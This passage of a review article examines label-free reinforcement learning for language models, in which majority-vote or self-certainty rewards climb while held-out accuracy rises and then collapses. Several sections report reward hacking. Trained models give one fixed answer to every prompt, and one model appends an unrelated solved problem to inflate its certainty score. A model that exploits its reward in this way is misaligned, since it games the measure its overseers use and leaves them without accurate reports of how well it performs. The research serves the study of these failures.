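# Rising self-reward and falling accuracy in label-free training of language models

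## Training a model on its own agreement or certainty

Label-free training applies reinforcement learning to a language model without using correct answers or human judgments. The model attempts a set of problems, a formula computes a reward from the model's own outputs, and training makes the outputs with higher rewards more likely. The formula measures either agreement (how often several attempts at one problem end in the same answer) or certainty (how strongly the model favours particular words as it writes). In several 2025 studies, this reward kept climbing while the model's accuracy on other problems rose and then fell.

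The method is attractive because answers cost money. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning needs problems with known solutions, and He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that reliable solutions become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in specialized fields. With a reward that comes from the model itself, training could use any problem that someone can write down, but the reward is useful only as long as agreement or certainty correlates with correctness.

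### One training step

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore produce a different solution each time it attempts the same problem. Reinforcement learning compares the attempts and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

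Many of the label-free studies do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of several attempts at the same problem as its yardstick. A step runs like this:

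1. Take a batch of problems and sample a group of $G$ solutions to each from the current model. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used 32 problems with 16 solutions each.
2. Compute a reward $r_i$ for every solution.
3. Compare each reward with its group. The result is the solution's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$, where the mean and standard deviation run over the $G$ solutions to that problem.
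4. Give every token in a solution that solution's advantage, and adjust the model so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.

Two restraints keep the model from changing too fast. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. A penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution is from that of a reference copy, usually an earlier version of the same model.

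Only differences within a group count, so a problem on which all solutions earn the same reward provides no training signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages where the rewards barely vary. If 15 of 16 solutions earn 1 and one earns 0, the one that earns 0 has an advantage of about −3.9, while each of the others has about +0.26. This strongly discourages a rare mistake when the reward is correctness, but when the reward is agreement, the discouraged solution may be the correct one.

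### Four ways to score a solution

Training with known answers uses a correctness reward. Write $\text{ans}(y)$ for the final answer that a program extracts from solution $y$, and $a^*$ for the correct answer:

$$r_{\text{correct}}(y) = 1 \text{ if } \text{ans}(y) = a^*, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

The majority-vote reward replaces $a^*$ with the most common answer among $N$ solutions that the model has just sampled:

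$$r_{\text{vote}}(y_i) = 1 \text{ if } \text{ans}(y_i) = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{ans}(y_j) = a], \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

The sum counts the votes for answer $a$, and the arg max picks the answer with the most votes as the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sampled 64 solutions for the vote and trained on 32 of them. "Majority" is a loose name, since the winner needs only more votes than any other answer and may have well under half. The formula does not depend on GRPO. Zuo and colleagues got closely matching results from GRPO, PPO and a third algorithm on a set of 500 competition problems.

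Certainty rewards need no vote and no final answer. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty, the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary $V$ the same probability, and the model's next-token distribution $p_t$:

$$r_{\text{cert}}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\, p_t(v)\big),$$

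where $T$ is the number of tokens in the solution. A model with no preference among tokens scores zero, and the score rises as the probabilities become more lopsided. Zhao and colleagues put this number where the correctness reward had been in GRPO and left the algorithm otherwise as it was.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded low token entropy instead. Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, and the reward is its negative, averaged over the solution:

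$$r_{\text{ent}}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

The two certainty rewards are closely related. Apart from a constant, negative entropy is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from $p_t$ to $U$. For a vocabulary of four tokens with equal probabilities, self-certainty is 0 and negative entropy is −1.39. If one token has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, self-certainty is 2.08 and negative entropy is −0.17. Negative entropy cannot exceed zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit because it keeps growing as the probabilities of the unlikely tokens shrink.

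Both can be used for tasks such as essays or long explanations, which have no short answer to count. They are also finer-grained than a vote, because two solutions with the same final answer can earn different scores.

### A vote that goes wrong

Suppose a model is asked to count the positive divisors of 72. The correct answer is 12. Of eight sampled solutions, five answer 10 because they leave out 1 and 72, two answer 12, and one uses the wrong formula and answers 6.

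| Answer | Solutions | Majority-vote reward | Advantage under the vote | Correctness reward | Advantage under correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |

The two rewards have opposite effects on seven of the eight solutions. Under the vote, the update makes both correct solutions less likely and all five that end in 10 more likely. If those five had ended in 12 instead, the two reward columns would have been identical, and the label-free update would have been the same as one using the answer key. So the quality of the training signal on a given problem depends on whether the model's most common answer is right.

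The next vote on the same problem starts from a model that favours 10 a little more. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns reward and its share of the vote grows from round to round. In an extreme case from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, gave 0 as its final answer regardless of the question. Because all the samples agreed, each earned the full reward. In one solution, the working reached the correct result, 68.4 grams of sucrose, but the final answer was still 0.

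*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a model can attain the highest possible majority-vote reward either by solving every problem every time or by giving one identical response to every prompt. The reward alone cannot distinguish these outcomes, and which one training moves toward depends on where the model starts and which is easier to learn.

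### The two curves

Training raises a proxy reward, here agreement or certainty, in place of accuracy. The average proxy reward in each batch, plotted against the training step, gives one curve. For the majority-vote reward, this average is the agreement rate, the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. In the divisor example, the agreement rate is 62.5% and accuracy is 25%. The training software already computes this average, so whoever runs the training can watch it live.

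Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on problems not used in training, so measuring it requires an answer key. Researchers test on published benchmarks, which have answer keys, so they can compare held-out accuracy with the proxy reward as training proceeds. A developer using the method as intended, on problems nobody has solved, sees only the proxy reward. Shafayat and colleagues propose keeping a small set of problems with known answers, solely to decide when to stop training. This works only if such problems exist and resemble the unsolved ones.

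Some accuracy figures in this literature are not strictly held-out. For their main results, Zuo and colleagues trained models on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested them on those same questions, though they also tested the trained models on other benchmarks. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained and tested on the same questions for every benchmark but one. No answers leak into training this way, but the accuracy measures how well the model does on problems it has practised.

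He and colleagues log two more quantities that also need the answer key. Pseudo-label accuracy is the share of vote winners that are correct. What they call reward accuracy is the share of individual rewards that match what a correctness check would have given. In the divisor example, pseudo-label accuracy is zero and reward accuracy is one in eight, since only the solution that answered 6 received the correct reward.

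When the curves separate, accuracy can plateau, decline from its peak, or fall below its starting level. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 30% to 50%. If accuracy then stays at 50% while the proxy reward climbs, the extra training uses computation without improving accuracy. If accuracy drops to 40%, the model is still better than at the start, but worse than a copy saved at the peak step, the step with the highest held-out accuracy. If it drops to 20%, the model is worse than before training. Below, "collapse" means a late state in which the proxy reward is near its maximum and accuracy is far below its peak, even if accuracy is still above its starting level.

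### Goodhart's law and learned reward models

The general pattern is much older than language models. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They credit the modern formulation to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, and say the main ideas had already appeared in Goodhart's 1975 paper on British monetary policy and in work by Donald Campbell from 1969.

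Gao and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a reward model, a separate network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Checking such a network against real people at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then optimized a language model against a proxy while also recording the gold score. They used reinforcement learning in one set of runs and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, in another.

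The gold score rose and then fell. As a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting one, it followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and $R = 0$ for the starting model. Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. A little calculus locates the turning points. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back at the starting model's level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. The best-of-$n$ curve returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak. These are properties of the fitted equations and need not hold far beyond the data, but the best-of-$n$ fit did pass a real test: Gao and colleagues chose its form on runs up to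 $n = 1{,}000$, and it held up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher. Using a larger language model hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. A KL penalty stopped the run earlier along the same curve but did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

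They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the language model drifting toward kinds of text absent from the reward model's training data, where its scores were no longer very reliable. If the proxy were just the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, selecting on it would bring smaller gains than the proxy score indicated, but never a loss.

Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning equation to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. *DeepSeek-R1* plots a run in which the score from a learned helpfulness model rises while results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, get worse. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason.

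A model's own vote is a proxy in the same sense as Gao and colleagues' reward model, but it changes with every update because the model that earns the reward also sets it. Their reward model stayed fixed while the language model changed, and it carried outside information from the gold model's labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness". The vote can improve with training, as Zuo and colleagues saw on one benchmark, where later pseudo-labels were more accurate than early ones. But the reward can also be wrong without any drift, as on the divisor problem, where it is wrong at the first step.

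The remedies also differ. Gao and colleagues calculate that periodically replacing the reward model with one trained on fresh human comparisons should soften the decline. A vote is retaken at every step, but it adds no information from outside the model. A larger reward model lowered $\beta$, whereas a larger vote only identifies the model's most likely answer more precisely. With 64 samples instead of eight, the reward on the question about the divisors of 72 would still go to the wrong answer, 10.

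## Majority-vote rewards and the accuracy curves they produced

### Gains on the test questions themselves

Training on majority votes can improve a model overall even when the vote is wrong on many problems. In April 2025, Zuo and colleagues reported large improvements from test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which the model trains on the same questions it must later answer. They ran it separately on AIME 2024 (30 problems from a hard American high-school contest), AMC (problems from the easier contests that lead up to it), MATH-500 (500 competition problems of mixed difficulty) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

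The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA-Diamond. Other model families gained less. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B went from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, and Mistral-Nemo gained about ten percentage points on both AMC and MATH-500 but dropped from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

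Two comparisons suggest that the vote was a good substitute for an answer key in these runs. On MATH-500, the TTRL accuracy curve stayed close to that of a model trained on the same questions with their correct answers. On every benchmark tested, a single attempt after training was also right more often, on average, than a 64-sample vote by the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A model that only learned to reproduce its initial votes could not have done this, so the votes must have improved during training.

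The AIME result is more surprising, because only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were correct. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still right. The untrained model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of its samples, and a wrong answer that differs from a wrong pseudo-label correctly receives a reward of 0, which they call a "lucky hit". But mostly correct rewards can still reinforce a wrong answer. If a wrong answer wins the vote with 16.6% of the samples, the other 83% can all correctly receive 0 while every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer. Under GRPO, each sample with the winning answer would then have an advantage of about +2.2, and any correct sample would have about −0.4.

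Zuo and colleagues used short training runs of 80 episodes on AIME, 30 on AMC and 10 on MATH-500. If an episode is one pass through the questions, the AIME run covered 2,400 questions in total, counting repeats, and the MATH-500 run covered 5,000.

The TTRL paper names collapse as a risk that the method shares with other reinforcement learning, but it reports a different kind of failure. In two failed AIME runs, with an unsuitable batch size or sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the samples are), token entropy stayed high throughout and the model never settled on answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500 gained 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. The paper attributes the smaller gain to the model knowing too little to learn from the hardest problems.

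Accuracy did not rise and then fall in any of these runs. Zuo and colleagues wrote that majority voting "mitigates reward hacking" (raising the reward without doing the task better) and that TTRL enables "unbounded lifelong learning" on large datasets. A few thousand attempts on small benchmarks cannot test either claim.

### A longer run on 17,398 problems

A month later, Shafayat and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a test, training on much larger sets of problems and measuring accuracy on problems outside those sets. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), uses the same reward, and their main experiments use the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each step, they sampled 32 solutions to each of 16 problems and used all 32 for both the majority vote and training.

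The algorithm was RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each solution's reward with the average of the other 31. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, the step in GRPO that enlarges the penalty for a rare dissenting answer, so that effect cannot explain the results. Training also included a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001.

The experiments used three training sets: 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, mostly from a competition mathematics website. Test scores were averaged over 32 attempts at each problem in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. The experiments also included matching models trained with correct answers.

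At first, majority-vote training and training on correct answers produced similar accuracy. With all three training sets, average test accuracy under majority-vote training peaked at roughly twice the base model's. With the MATH and old AIME problems, this peak matched the best result from training on correct answers, within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, the peak was about 75% of the final accuracy of the model trained on correct answers.

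Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then fell, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving slowly. The peak came at nearly the same step on all the held-out tests, so the fall is unlikely to be a quirk of one small benchmark. As accuracy fell, agreement jumped towards its maximum. The KL divergence from the original model rose sharply at the same point, despite the penalty on it.

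At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps. The peak therefore came after the model had seen between 37% and 55% of the problems. The decline began before any problem was repeated, so overfitting in the usual sense, where a model memorizes examples it has seen too often, cannot explain it.

When the model was training on MATH, accuracy also collapsed, but only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. On the old AIME problems, accuracy did not fall in ten passes, although ten passes through 919 problems is only about 570 steps, roughly where the DAPO run peaked. Shafayat and colleagues repeated the experiments with a larger and more general model, Qwen3-14B-Base. Its accuracy also collapsed on DAPO but remained stable on MATH, and the results on the old AIME problems were mixed.

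### What the collapsed model wrote

Shafayat and colleagues read the model's outputs and found that, after 1,200 steps on DAPO, it gave 1 as its final answer to every prompt. The rise in agreement and fall in accuracy alone could also have meant that the model had become consistently wrong in a different way on each problem.

In one of their examples, the model had to count the positive perfect squares less than 2023 that are divisible by 5. The answer is 8. Before training, the model began a sensible solution by working out that the largest possible root is 44 and that the root must be divisible by 5. After 1,200 steps, its whole response was the word "espionage", a dash, and a boxed 1. It answered a question about number bases with a string of slashes and another boxed 1.

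The text before the answer was close to random, and its token entropy was very high. A majority vote counts only final answers, so the model could earn the full reward while its wording became less and less predictable. Agreement among answers can therefore rise while certainty about individual tokens falls, and this kind of collapse does not require a fall in token entropy.

The small Qwen model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* worked out the mass of sucrose correctly and then answered 0. This failure was harder to notice than the DAPO model's, which was obvious from the first word. Someone who read only the working would have thought the Qwen model was fine.

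### Repeating the result with other models

Other groups have since seen the same fall. In *M-GRPO*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) reproduced SRT with Qwen3-4B-Base and the MATH training problems, and they give numbers where Shafayat and colleagues mostly show curves. By the end of training, the model scored lower on both MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond than it had before training. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose from 61.5% to 79.2% at the best checkpoint, then fell to 47.5%. On GPQA-Diamond, it rose from 34.4% to 38.3%, then fell to 28.5%.

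On the hardest tests, the model lost only part of its gains. Accuracy rose from 0.8% to 12.5% on AIME 2024, then fell to 7.5%. On a programming benchmark, it rose from 9.6% to 19.7%, then fell to 16.1%. Bai and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by hand, using the correct answers. This inflates the peak somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the drop of more than 30 points on MATH-500.

Training with majority votes of 16, 32, 64 and 128 samples produced best MATH-500 scores of 75.2%, 74.1%, 79.2% and 76.2%, respectively. The best score did not rise steadily with vote size, and larger votes delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

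Bai and colleagues describe a training reward that rises and then crashes together with test accuracy, whereas in the DAPO run agreement rose as accuracy fell. The reward in their plots may be correctness instead of agreement, because they mention an "accuracy reward" when explaining how they chose checkpoints. Either way, the accuracy figures are good evidence of a decline, but the reward plots are weaker evidence that reward and accuracy diverged.

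*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports results for three more models trained on MATH with majority-vote rewards: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. The accuracy of the majority vote fell sharply for all three, so the pseudo-labels got worse, not just the individual attempts. Zuo and colleagues had seen the vote become more accurate during training on AMC, so this kind of training can evidently improve or worsen the pseudo-labels.

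### Problems that the model writes itself

All of these experiments used problems written by people. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that attempts them, and trains the two in alternation.

The Challenger's reward depends on how far the Solver agrees with itself. The Solver answers each new problem ten times, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match the most common one. The main part of the reward is

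$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

which is highest when exactly half the answers match. A penalty for near-duplicate problems is then subtracted. After this training, the Challenger writes 8,000 candidate problems, and Huang and colleagues keep those on which between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers agree. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and the Solver trains on these fixed labels for 15 steps before the next round begins.

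The filter removes problems that are too easy, along with many that are ambiguous or badly posed. Removing it lowered the average score on mathematics benchmarks from 49.1% to 47.4% and the score on general reasoning from 31.2% to 26.7%. The filter also limits every pseudo-label, in every round, to at most seven votes out of ten. Because the Challenger is trained to produce problems that split the Solver's vote, high agreement on one round's problems does not carry over to the next, so a single rising agreement curve would not describe this kind of training well.

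Three rounds of training, or 45 Solver steps, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.9%. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 48.6% to 53.7%. A 3-billion-parameter model derived from Meta's Llama improved less, from 26.6% to 29.3%.

When Huang and colleagues continued training for more rounds, accuracy eventually fell at every model size they tried. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round and the 4-billion-parameter model after the third. Larger models generally peaked later. The main results for the 4-billion-parameter model were taken at its peak. Taking each round's labels from the model that the previous round had produced was enough to cause the decline, even though the labels stayed fixed within each round.

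Five rounds of training do not always lower accuracy. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains vision-language models, which take both images and text, with no outside data. With Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, average accuracy on visual mathematics problems rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and to 56.6% after five. Another language model graded the answers. Accuracy was still rising when the experiment stopped, so the result does not show how long such training can keep working, and R-Zero's larger models had also improved for several rounds before they declined.

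### Higher accuracy with fewer correct alternatives

A model's accuracy can hold steady while it loses the ability to solve some problems at all. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* by measuring pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with TTRL on three sets of problems and tested each trained model on five benchmarks, giving 30 comparisons with the base models. Pass@1 rose in 28 of these comparisons, but pass@16 fell in 24.

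The clearest case is the 4-billion-parameter model trained on AIME 2024. Training raised its pass@1 on those problems from 10.0% to 16.7% but lowered its pass@16 from 32.4% to 16.7%. Because the two scores were then equal, repeated attempts made no difference. The model solved five of the 30 problems every time and never solved the other 25, although it had previously solved about ten at least occasionally. On AIME 2025, which it had not trained on, pass@16 fell from 30.0% to 18.5% and pass@1 from 5.5% to 4.6%.

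Lost alternatives matter for later training because a wrong vote can be corrected only if the right answer still appears among the samples. In a run on MATH-500, Zhou and colleagues measured how often a correct answer appeared among the remaining samples when the vote was wrong. The share of these problems with at least one correct sample fell from 45.1% at step 40 to 38.3% at step 105.

Judged by single-attempt accuracy alone, these runs plateaued rather than collapsed. Token entropy and solution length dropped early and stayed low, and accuracy on AIME 2025 then remained roughly flat. Zhou and colleagues' method, EVOL-RL, adds a reward for unusual reasoning. With it, the share of problems the vote decided wrongly that still had a correct sample rose to 55.5% by step 105, so using votes does not make the loss unavoidable.

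### Run length and data

The table compares the main runs. A "pass" is one trip through the training problems. Accuracy is for single attempts, and an asterisk means it was measured on the training problems.

| Study | Model | Training problems | Votes and length | Accuracy and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 (30) | 64 votes, 80 episodes | 12.9% to 40.2%*; no fall reported |
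| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO (17,398) | 32 votes, 1,200 steps (1.1 passes) | Roughly doubles by steps 400–600, then collapses; reward near maximum |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH (12,000) | 32 votes, more than 2 passes | Roughly doubles, then collapses after the second pass |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 1983–2023 (919) | 32 votes, 10 passes (about 570 steps) | Roughly doubles; no fall |
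| Bai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH training set | 16 to 128 votes | 61.5% to 79.2% to 47.5% on MATH-500 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Written by the model | 10 votes, 45 steps to the peak | 42.6% to 49.9%, then falls in later rounds |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 (500) | At least 105 steps | 67.4% to 79.3%*; pass@16 falls from 89.6% to 83.2%* |

The optimistic and pessimistic results seem to conflict mostly because the runs stopped at different points. Zuo's and Shafayat's groups used the same 7-billion-parameter model. In the DAPO run, accuracy peaked after the model had worked on 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The TTRL runs ended after an estimated 2,400 problems on AIME and 5,000 on MATH-500, counting repeats. The comparison is rough because the learning rates and algorithms differed, but by this count the TTRL runs stopped before the point where accuracy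 began to fall in the DAPO run.

Training length alone cannot explain the decline in accuracy. The MATH run went through about 24,000 problems before it collapsed, at least two and a half times as many as the DAPO run took to reach its peak. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO for three passes, about as many steps as one pass through the full set, agreement levelled off at around 0.9 and accuracy did not fall. Accuracy seems to have declined sooner when the problems were harder for the model.

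The number of different problems also appears to matter. Shafayat and colleagues ran their own version of test-time training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and it did not collapse. The reward came close to its maximum and accuracy levelled off. By the end the model gave a single answer to nearly every problem, but it had settled on each answer separately rather than converging on one answer for all the problems. Once every sample agrees, training has no signal left and the model stops changing. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) claims more generally that collapse appears only when training uses many problems.

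A stable model can still be wrong, though. The smaller model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same 30 problems ended up never solving 25 of them.

Even among the short runs, results differ on how much training improves on voting. Zuo and colleagues found that the trained model did well beyond what voting with the original model could achieve. Shafayat and colleagues compared votes over 32 samples before and after training and found only a limited gain, with larger gains on larger test sets. Much of the jump in single-attempt accuracy on AIME may therefore come from the model learning to give on its first try an answer that it would previously have reached by voting.

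*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that training on majority votes tracks training on verified answers. It tries to explain when majority votes can replace verified answers, but grants that the conditions for success remain unsettled. In the DAPO run, the two kinds of training stayed close only for the first few hundred steps.

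## Certainty and entropy rewards and the accuracy curves they produced

Rewarding a model's certainty can also raise its accuracy and then lower it. The first papers on these rewards came out in May 2025 and mostly reported the rise. Their runs were short, and some of their design choices would have hidden a decline.

### Intuitor's single pass through MATH

Zhao and colleagues used their self-certainty method, Intuitor, to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on the 7,500 problems of the standard MATH training set. Training ran for 58 steps, or about one pass through the problems. Each step used 128 problems with seven solutions each.

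The larger model's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH-500 and from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Training on correct answers did slightly better (63.6% and 82.6%), and so did majority voting (63.6% and 82.0%). Self-certainty did better on programming, although none of the training problems involved it. On the LiveCodeBench programming test, it raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct answers left it at 8.5%. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH-500. It had started so low because it often answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Much of its gain therefore came from learning to respond to the prompt at all.

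Zhao and colleagues also measured accuracy at step 10, when the 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% on MATH-500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, slightly better than at the end of training. Over the same 48 steps, the model trained on correct answers improved from 59.6% to 63.6% on MATH-500 and from 75.8% to 82.6% on GSM8K. The drops under self-certainty are small enough to be chance, but the later steps brought no gain on these two tests. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, shrank towards zero by the last step, so the curve would probably have flattened there under any reward.

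The original recipe failed on Qwen2.5-7B. Even before training, this model tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training made this worse. Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more solutions per problem. Accuracy on MATH-500 then rose from 63.6% to 75.0%, the same as when the model was trained with correct answers. At three times the new learning rate, accuracy rose briefly and then fell.

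### A frozen scorer

A certainty score depends on which model computes it. In Intuitor, the model being trained scores its own solutions, so the scorer changes with every update. Zhao and colleagues compared this with scoring by a frozen copy of the original model, using 224 solutions per update in both cases.

In the run with the frozen scorer, responses suddenly became much longer near step 100, and validation accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to add a second, already solved problem after its answer to the first. Self-certainty is an average over all the tokens in a response, so a stretch of easy, predictable text can raise it even if it is unrelated to the question. The run with the updated scorer stayed stable.

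Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation. Their Qwen2.5-7B result is evidence against so strong a claim, because that model added unrelated problems more often as it trained, even though it was scoring itself. Updating the scorer may reduce the reward for this behavior, but it does not rule the behavior out.

### Entropy rewards and early stopping

Two other groups rewarded low token entropy that month, but neither designed experiments likely to reveal a decline in accuracy. Prabhudesai and colleagues reported that their method, RENT, improved Qwen and Mistral models on mathematics and science benchmarks. Most of their tests reused the training questions and so could not show a fall in held-out accuracy. They also found that lower entropy near the end of a solution, especially in the final answer, correlated with higher accuracy, while entropy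 in the early tokens was only weakly related to it.

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used larger training sets in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics problems and another 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 programming problems, with four solutions to each problem. On most tests, entropy rewards were competitive with training on correct answers, and on three they did better. Llama-3.1-8B gained less. The method did not improve results on a task about individual people's values, where certainty is a poor guide to quality.

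All of these reinforcement-learning runs used early stopping, which ends training according to results on a validation set, so the reported models come from around the peak. Agarwal and colleagues write that their method can converge on large datasets, but the runs don't show what further training would have done. If the validation results were accuracy scores, choosing when to stop required an answer key. The runs may also have been short, since one pass through the mathematics problems takes only about 68 steps if each step uses 512 problems.

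The same paper also lowers entropy without any training, by adjusting the next-token probabilities as the model writes. This alone improved results on hard tasks such as scientific programming, so part of the early gain from entropy rewards may come from making sampling less random.

In a longer comparison, accuracy did decline under an entropy reward. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for two passes over the data, once with negative entropy as the reward and once with self-certainty. Both runs reached about the same peak accuracy. Accuracy then stayed near that level under self-certainty but fell steadily under negative entropy, while responses kept getting longer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, which already tended to repeat itself, fared much worse with the entropy reward. After a few updates, it produced the same character over and over, whatever the prompt.

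### One problem and ten steps

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) minimized token entropy directly as a loss, instead of using reinforcement learning to score and compare whole solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem, about wind pressure on a sail, for only ten steps. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 29.2% to 51.1%, and its MATH-500 score rose from 53.0% to 78.8%.

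Gao and colleagues stopped at ten steps because average accuracy on four mathematics tests peaked around then and began to fall, while the entropy loss kept improving. The averages come from 16 runs with different random seeds. They conclude that minimizing entropy reshapes the probabilities a model already has and does not teach it anything new, which would explain why the benefit runs out so quickly. Zhao and colleagues saw a more severe decline when they used self-certainty as a direct loss. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, although reinforcement learning with the same score remained stable.

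The large gains are close to a best case. Average scores differed by up to a factor of two between runs that differed only in their seed. Gao and colleagues reported models trained at a sampling temperature of 0.5 because results varied more at that temperature and so reached higher peaks. They also chose a problem that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which requires an answer key even though the training does not. The key for the sail problem gives a wind speed of 12.8 miles per hour, but the correct value is about 12.7.

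Results with other starting models were weaker. The six-benchmark average rose from 37.3% to 42.9% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 32.0% to 33.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. It fell from 50.3% to 49.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions, and from 49.3% to 44.5% for a model already trained with reinforcement learning on correct answers. Minimizing entropy after reinforcement learning steadily lowered accuracy, whereas reinforcement learning after entropy minimization raised it.

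A later version of the work, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, reports that about ten training steps produced substantial gains in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on decontaminated data. The early rise therefore does not depend on the Qwen models.

### Three rewards over 80 steps

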